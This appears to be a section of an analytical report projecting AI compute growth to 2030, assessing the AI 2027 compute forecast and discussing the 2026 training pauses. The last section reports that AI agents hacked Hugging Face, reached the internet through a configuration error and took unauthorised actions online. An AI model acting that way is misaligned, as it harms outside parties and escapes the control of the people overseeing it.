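At today's pace, a developer loses little by waiting 90 days. Under monthly doubling, a competitor could complete two consecutive training runs of optimal length in that time. The developer could start its next run without the new model's help, but it would be training a successor to a model it had not finished testing.

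### Compute in 2028 and 2030

If the world's stock of AI compute grows 2.5-fold in 2026, it will reach about 50 million H100e by the end of the year. The table shows how that total would grow at four different doubling times. The power estimates are based on 1.5 kilowatts per H100e at the end of 2025, with energy efficiency improving by a third each year.

| Doubling time from the end of 2026 | End of 2028 (H100e) | Power in 2028 | End of 2030 (H100e) | Power in 2030 |
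|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 200 million | 130 GW | 800 million | 280 GW |
| 9 months | 320 million | 200 GW | 2 billion | 700 GW |
| 6 months | 800 million | 500 GW | 13 billion | 4,600 GW |
| 1 month | 8 × 10^14 (impossible) | 530,000 TW | 1.4 × 10^22 (impossible) | 5 × 10^12 TW |

Monthly doubling becomes impossible by about the middle of 2027, when AI would need as much electricity as the whole world now generates. Six-month doubling would reach the same point in late 2030. Doubling every nine months looks physically possible until then, but it would probably require about $8 trillion of capital spending in 2030.

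Suppose a developer trains a single model on 1% of the world's chips for three months, at 40% of their peak speed. If compute doubles every nine months, the run would use about 2 × 10^28 FLOP at the end of 2028, or about 1,000 times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. At the end of 2030, it would use about 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP, or about 6,000 times the GPT-4 estimate.

Even so, training compute would fall behind its historical trend. If it kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4, a training run would use about 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 3.3 × 10^30 by the end of 2030. Completing runs of those sizes in three months would take about 7% of the world's chips in 2028 and a quarter of them in 2030. Nine-month runs would reduce those shares to about 2% and 9%, but the developer's methods would be nine months old by the end.

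### How the AI 2027 forecast has done

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, April 2025) predicted the world's AI compute through 2027. It supports *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research that year. The table compares some of its figures with Epoch AI's later estimates.

| | Dean | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 million H100e | about 7 million |
| New compute in 2025 | 11 million H100e | about 13 million |
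| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | about 20 million sold, 12–16 million running |
| Power needed, end of 2025 | 15 GW | about 30 GW |

Dean's total for 2025 was about 10% below Epoch AI's count of chips sold. It was that close because he started from too high a base, which partly offset his underestimate of growth. He expected the stock to grow 2.1-fold, but it tripled. He forecast 40 million H100e for the end of 2026, and the world is on course for about 50 million. So far, the scenario's hardware forecast has been slightly too low, even though the scenario is known for being fast.

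Dean's forecasts for the size of training runs look much too high. He expected the leading company to finish a run of 10^27 FLOP by May 2025 and one of 4 × 10^27 by February 2026, but the largest known run is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26. Some developers may have trained larger models without disclosing it, but a more likely reason for the gap is that Dean assumed 40% of the leading company's compute would go to training runs and only about 5% to experiments. OpenAI used most of its compute for experiments in 2024. Dean described this part of the forecast as a best guess.

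Dean also expected growth to slow after 2027, when a wafer shortage would limit increases in chip production to about 25% a year. If chips kept improving 1.35-fold a year, as he assumed, new compute would then grow 1.7-fold a year and double only every 16 months.

### The training pauses of 2026

Developers do not always do the largest training run their compute would allow. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold in mid-August, while smaller ones continued. OpenAI says that stricter security brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

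OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed both reinforcement learning and its own use of the models. Even if all of OpenAI's chips had been idle throughout the 11-day pause, it would have lost only 3% of a year's computing time.

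In September, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused some reinforcement learning after its agents took unauthorised actions online. The company's share prospectus later disclosed that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month, according to UA.News' *Anthropic halted AI model training for more than a month*. On 30 November, Amodei said that pretraining of the next model would move from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. UNN reports that he described the delay as a precaution, not a response to any incident, and said he would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January.

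Postponing a training run rarely leaves all its chips idle. OpenAI moved most of the capacity it freed in August to other models, and Anthropic could use its chips to serve more customers. The delayed run can also start on more chips. If Anthropic's capacity doubles every six months, as its spending on compute does, a six-week delay would give the new model about 17% more computing power.
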